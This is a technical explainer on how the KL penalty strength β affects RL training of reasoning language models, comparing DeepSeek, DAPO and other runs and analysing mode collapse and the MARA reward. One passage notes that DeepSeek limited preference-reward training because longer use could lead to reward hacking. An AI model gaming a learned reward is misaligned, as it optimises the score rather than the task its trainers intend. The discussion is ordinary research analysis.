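If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being right by exp(1/β). When the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 23% of the time at a β of 1, 94% at 0.2 and 99.96% at 0.1. Lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 therefore makes no practical difference to accuracy at the optimum.

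The choice matters in practice because reasoning responses are long. A right answer earns 1 point whatever its length, while the KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 10,000-token response is 500 nats, so the penalty is 20 points with a β of 0.04 and 0.5 points with a β of 0.001. Accuracy requires very little of that divergence. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that always solved it but otherwise kept the reference model's habits would have a divergence of only ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats.

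Dymetman uses the term "filtered model" for the reference model restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Of all the policies that are always right, it is the closest to the reference model. The optimum approaches the filtered model as β falls towards zero. But when β is exactly zero, every policy that is always right gets the same top score, including one that has memorised a single solution.

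### Settings in published runs

DeepSeekMath, the 2024 project that introduced GRPO, used a β of 0.04. Most later settings are lower. The table compares DeepSeekMath with DeepSeek-R1 and three other runs. *DAPO* (2025) is an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek model, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model trained on two GPUs to solve science and maths problems.

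| Run | β | Where the penalty enters | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Loss | A penalty in the reward would complicate the advantages |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps | Loss | Long training needs room to explore but also some stability |
| DAPO | None | None | Long reasoning moves far from the starting model anyway |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by type of task | Loss, with a corrected k3 | A weak penalty or none can work better in maths |
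| Aryabhata 2 | None | None | The policy and reference model did not fit in memory together |

The R1 team kept a very weak penalty. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400 steps. By the earlier arithmetic for reference resets, 26 rounds at a β of 0.001 are equivalent to a penalty of about 0.00004 towards the original model, if every round reaches its optimum. Clipping added little restraint in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. The team set ε to 10, so a token's probability could become 11 times as high before clipping took effect, and there was no lower limit.

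The report also explains that the penalty is in the loss because PPO's penalty in the reward accumulates over a response, which may discourage long reasoning. At a KL of 0.05 nats per token and a β of 0.001, another 1,000 tokens would lower the reward by 0.05 points.

Outsiders can't tell what β was for some leading models. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI's post on its reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details, though DeepSeek's settings are now public. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists MiniMax-M1 and Magistral among the large models trained without a penalty, and Kimi k1.5 and Cursor's Composer 2 among those trained with one.

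A paper's objective can also include a KL penalty that wasn't used in training. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that use software tools, includes the k3 penalty in its objective but sets β to 0.0. Clipping limits the distance from the policy that sampled the batch, though the paper says it prevents excessive deviation from the reference policy. In the one-step case for which the paper writes out its loss, the distance from the sampling policy is always zero.

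### The case for removing it

The DAPO team argues that RLHF should keep a model close to where it started, but that learning to reason at length changes the model so much that this restriction is unnecessary. They trained Qwen2.5-32B to score 50% on AIME 2024, an American maths competition. DeepSeek's run from the same starting model had reached 47% with twice as many steps, and plain GRPO reached 30%.

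The team measured its changes one after another. The largest gain, 8 points, came with the last change, which replaces prompts that the policy always or never solves, since their responses all have zero advantage. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 added 2 points, because the old limit slowed the growth of rare tokens' probabilities. If every batch raised a token's probability as far as clipping allowed, a token that started at 0.01 would reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The team did not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty separately. The result is good evidence that long training can succeed without a penalty, but it doesn't show how much the removal helped.

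Saving memory is a weaker reason for large laboratories to drop the KL penalty than for small ones. By the earlier estimate, the frozen reference model adds about an eighth to the memory the policy needs. That was too much for Aryabhata 2's two GPUs. DeepSeek's system avoids the problem by moving idle models out of GPU memory between stages, though the reference model still has to process every response.

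Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, examined a case where the penalty hinders learning. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Most of the working was routine, but a few "critical tokens" decided the result. For example, a model trained on three digits tended to treat 1381 as if it were shorter, and after that mistake it never reached the correct sum. The model's predictions were noticeably less certain at the critical tokens than elsewhere.

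A standard penalty discourages change at a critical token as much as anywhere else. Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied each token's penalty by

( (H_max − H) / H_max )^k

where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k is a constant. As an invented example, take a vocabulary of 20 characters and a k of 10. If the reference model is split evenly between two characters, the multiplier is 0.07. If it gives one of them 99%, the multiplier is 0.83. The policy can therefore change its mind cheaply where the reference model was unsure.

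Models trained on sums with up to seven digits did clearly better on eight-digit sums with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to its starting level. The paper's title goes further than the experiment, which only relaxes the penalty. Because the experiment compares the weighted penalty with the standard one, it can't show that a weighted penalty beats none. The method fails where the reference model is confidently wrong, because the penalty is then close to full strength.

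Mittal and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems for 1,000 steps with leave-one-out baselines. The table shows the model's accuracy on three competitions at the end of training, and the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2024, 16 attempts |
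| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% | 45.6% |
| β = 0.01 | 36.9% | 29.3% | 12.1% | 56.7% |
| β = 0.0001 | 45.3% | 35.8% | 16.0% | 71.1% |
| β = 0 | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 66.7% |

They conclude that lowering β, and so relying more on the task reward, improves performance. The table supports that down to 0.0001 but not for the last step to zero. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 4.4-point difference in the first column is little more than one problem, and it is safest to treat 0.0001 and zero as about equally good. The two settings also performed similarly with 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, scoring within a point of each other. Responses in the main runs were at most 4,096 tokens long, compared with up to 65,536 for R1-Zero, so a β of 0.01 might do more harm in longer training.

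### What a penalty might still protect

A penalty can still help when the reward doesn't check whether the answer is correct. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards based on the model's own certainty, and reports that a β of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reasoning models are also usually trained partly on learned rewards. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. To prevent this, the team evidently relied more on stopping early than on the KL penalty, which had a β of 0.001.

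Another argument for the penalty is that it may stabilize training on old samples. Shah and colleagues found that a correctly placed penalty made asynchronous training more stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end, and its error rate rose during training. But those models started from random weights and had no reference model. The penalty, with a β of 0.04, measured the distance from the policy that had generated the batch, so the result supports restraining each update but is little evidence about anchoring to the starting model.

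To handle old samples, the DeepSeek-V3.2 team leaves a response out of the policy update if its advantage is negative and the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. The team also kept the reference penalty, with the ratio that corrects k3's gradient, and reports that training was unstable without this correction.

In 2019 the penalty was meant partly to keep text readable, but R1-Zero, trained with a small β, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Resetting the reference model may have made this worse, because once the policy mixes languages, a reference model copied from it does too, and the penalty then discourages the policy from moving away from the mixture. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which lowered performance slightly.

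The remaining argument is that a model trained to solve maths problems might lose general skills that the training never uses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning has some built-in protection against this. The policy samples responses that it already gives high probability and then shifts probability among them, so each update leads to a nearby policy. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from other sources, which may be far from what the model would produce.

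*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and reports that models forgot less under reinforcement learning, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy training, in which the policy learns from its own current samples, favours the solutions closest to the starting model.

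For example, suppose the reference model writes a wrong answer with probability 0.90 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. The closest policy that is right 99% of the time has a KL divergence of 2.22 nats from the reference. If each response has its own logit, exact gradient ascent on the reward with no penalty gets nearly as close, reaching 99% accuracy at 2.31 nats. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use the rarer right answer could reach the same accuracy at 4.50 nats.

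This comparison is with supervised training, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning stays close enough to the starting model. InstructGPT lost some general skills during PPO despite its KL penalty. The comparison still weakens the case for a large β, since much of the closeness comes from sampling from the policy.

### Two right answers at nine to one

Staying close to the reference model does not guarantee variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect training would often produce a policy with few answers. One reason is that responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at the optimum, as in the GPT-2 case. The same three responses illustrate this, since both right answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0.

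| β | Wrong answer | Commoner right answer | Rarer right answer | Ratio of right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 to 1 |

A forward KL penalty also preserves the ratio. If the reference model preferred one answer over another by a million to one, the optimal policy would too, and a reader would almost never see the other answer.

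At the values of β now in use, even a trivial difference in reward also makes the optimal policy almost always write the same answer. If a length penalty reduces the more common answer's reward to 0.9, the optimal policy still writes that answer more often when β is above 0.046, but writes the rarer one more often when β is lower. At 0.001, it writes the rarer answer about 3 × 10⁴² times as often as the more common one.

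The theory explains only part of the collapse in the paper's own experiments. The team asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model already preferred. According to the theory, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can never favour 2. Training must therefore have gone wrong in the runs that settled on 2.

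Without a penalty, training can shift the policy heavily towards one right answer. In the three-response example, the policy draws the more common right answer more often, so that answer gets more reinforcement. When accuracy reaches 99%, the ratio of the two right answers has gone from 9 to 1 to about 240 to 1. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but its effect is very weak. Dropping the rarer answer adds only ln(10/9), or 0.105 nats, to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by about 0.0001 points at a β of 0.001. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards one answer to the expected reward itself, with the KL term only opposing it. Its remedy divides each reward by the policy's probability for that outcome, so that rare right answers get larger rewards.

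Dymetman adds a cause that would remain even if training found the best policy the network can represent. A real network may not be able to match the filtered model exactly, and then it must trade accuracy against variety. In an example with five outputs, three of them right, one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. The second policy is 0.78 nats further from the reference model, but it scores higher on the penalized objective at any β below about 0.064.

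Even so, reinforcement learning without a penalty doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In Mittal's runs with β set to zero, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 45.6% to 66.7%. For the smaller Qwen model on an easier test, the share hardly changed, going from 87.5% to 87.9%. This measure only records whether any attempt succeeds, so it can rise even if the policy uses fewer methods on each problem.

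### Rewarding the rarer answer

To get an even spread, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes the acceptable response that the reference model finds likeliest in each batch as an anchor, z. It then gives every acceptable response y the reward

r(z) + β × ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's bias toward the more common right answer. If that answer is the anchor and β is 0.001, the rarer right answer gets an extra 0.001 × ln 9, or 0.0022 points, and the optimal policy writes both equally often. Unacceptable responses keep their ordinary rewards.

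On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often while still getting the format right. The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a learned reward model and judged the results with a different one. MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, against 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for leave-one-out baselines. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the forward version has a convincing lead. It also gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 4.0 for GRPO, but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve.

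The third test was drug design, where a model writes molecules as strings and a simulation scores them. At the lower of two score thresholds, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method on each of two tasks. A broader measure of the molecules' diversity showed no clear gain.

An even spread is attractive for two numbers or a list of molecules, but less so for long text. The reference model gives some right answers a higher probability than others, partly because they are clearly written rather than rambling, and MARA's target removes these differences along with the rest. At a β of 0.001, a correct proof that is 100 nats less likely than the anchor under the reference model would get a bonus of 0.1 points, whether it was original or badly written.
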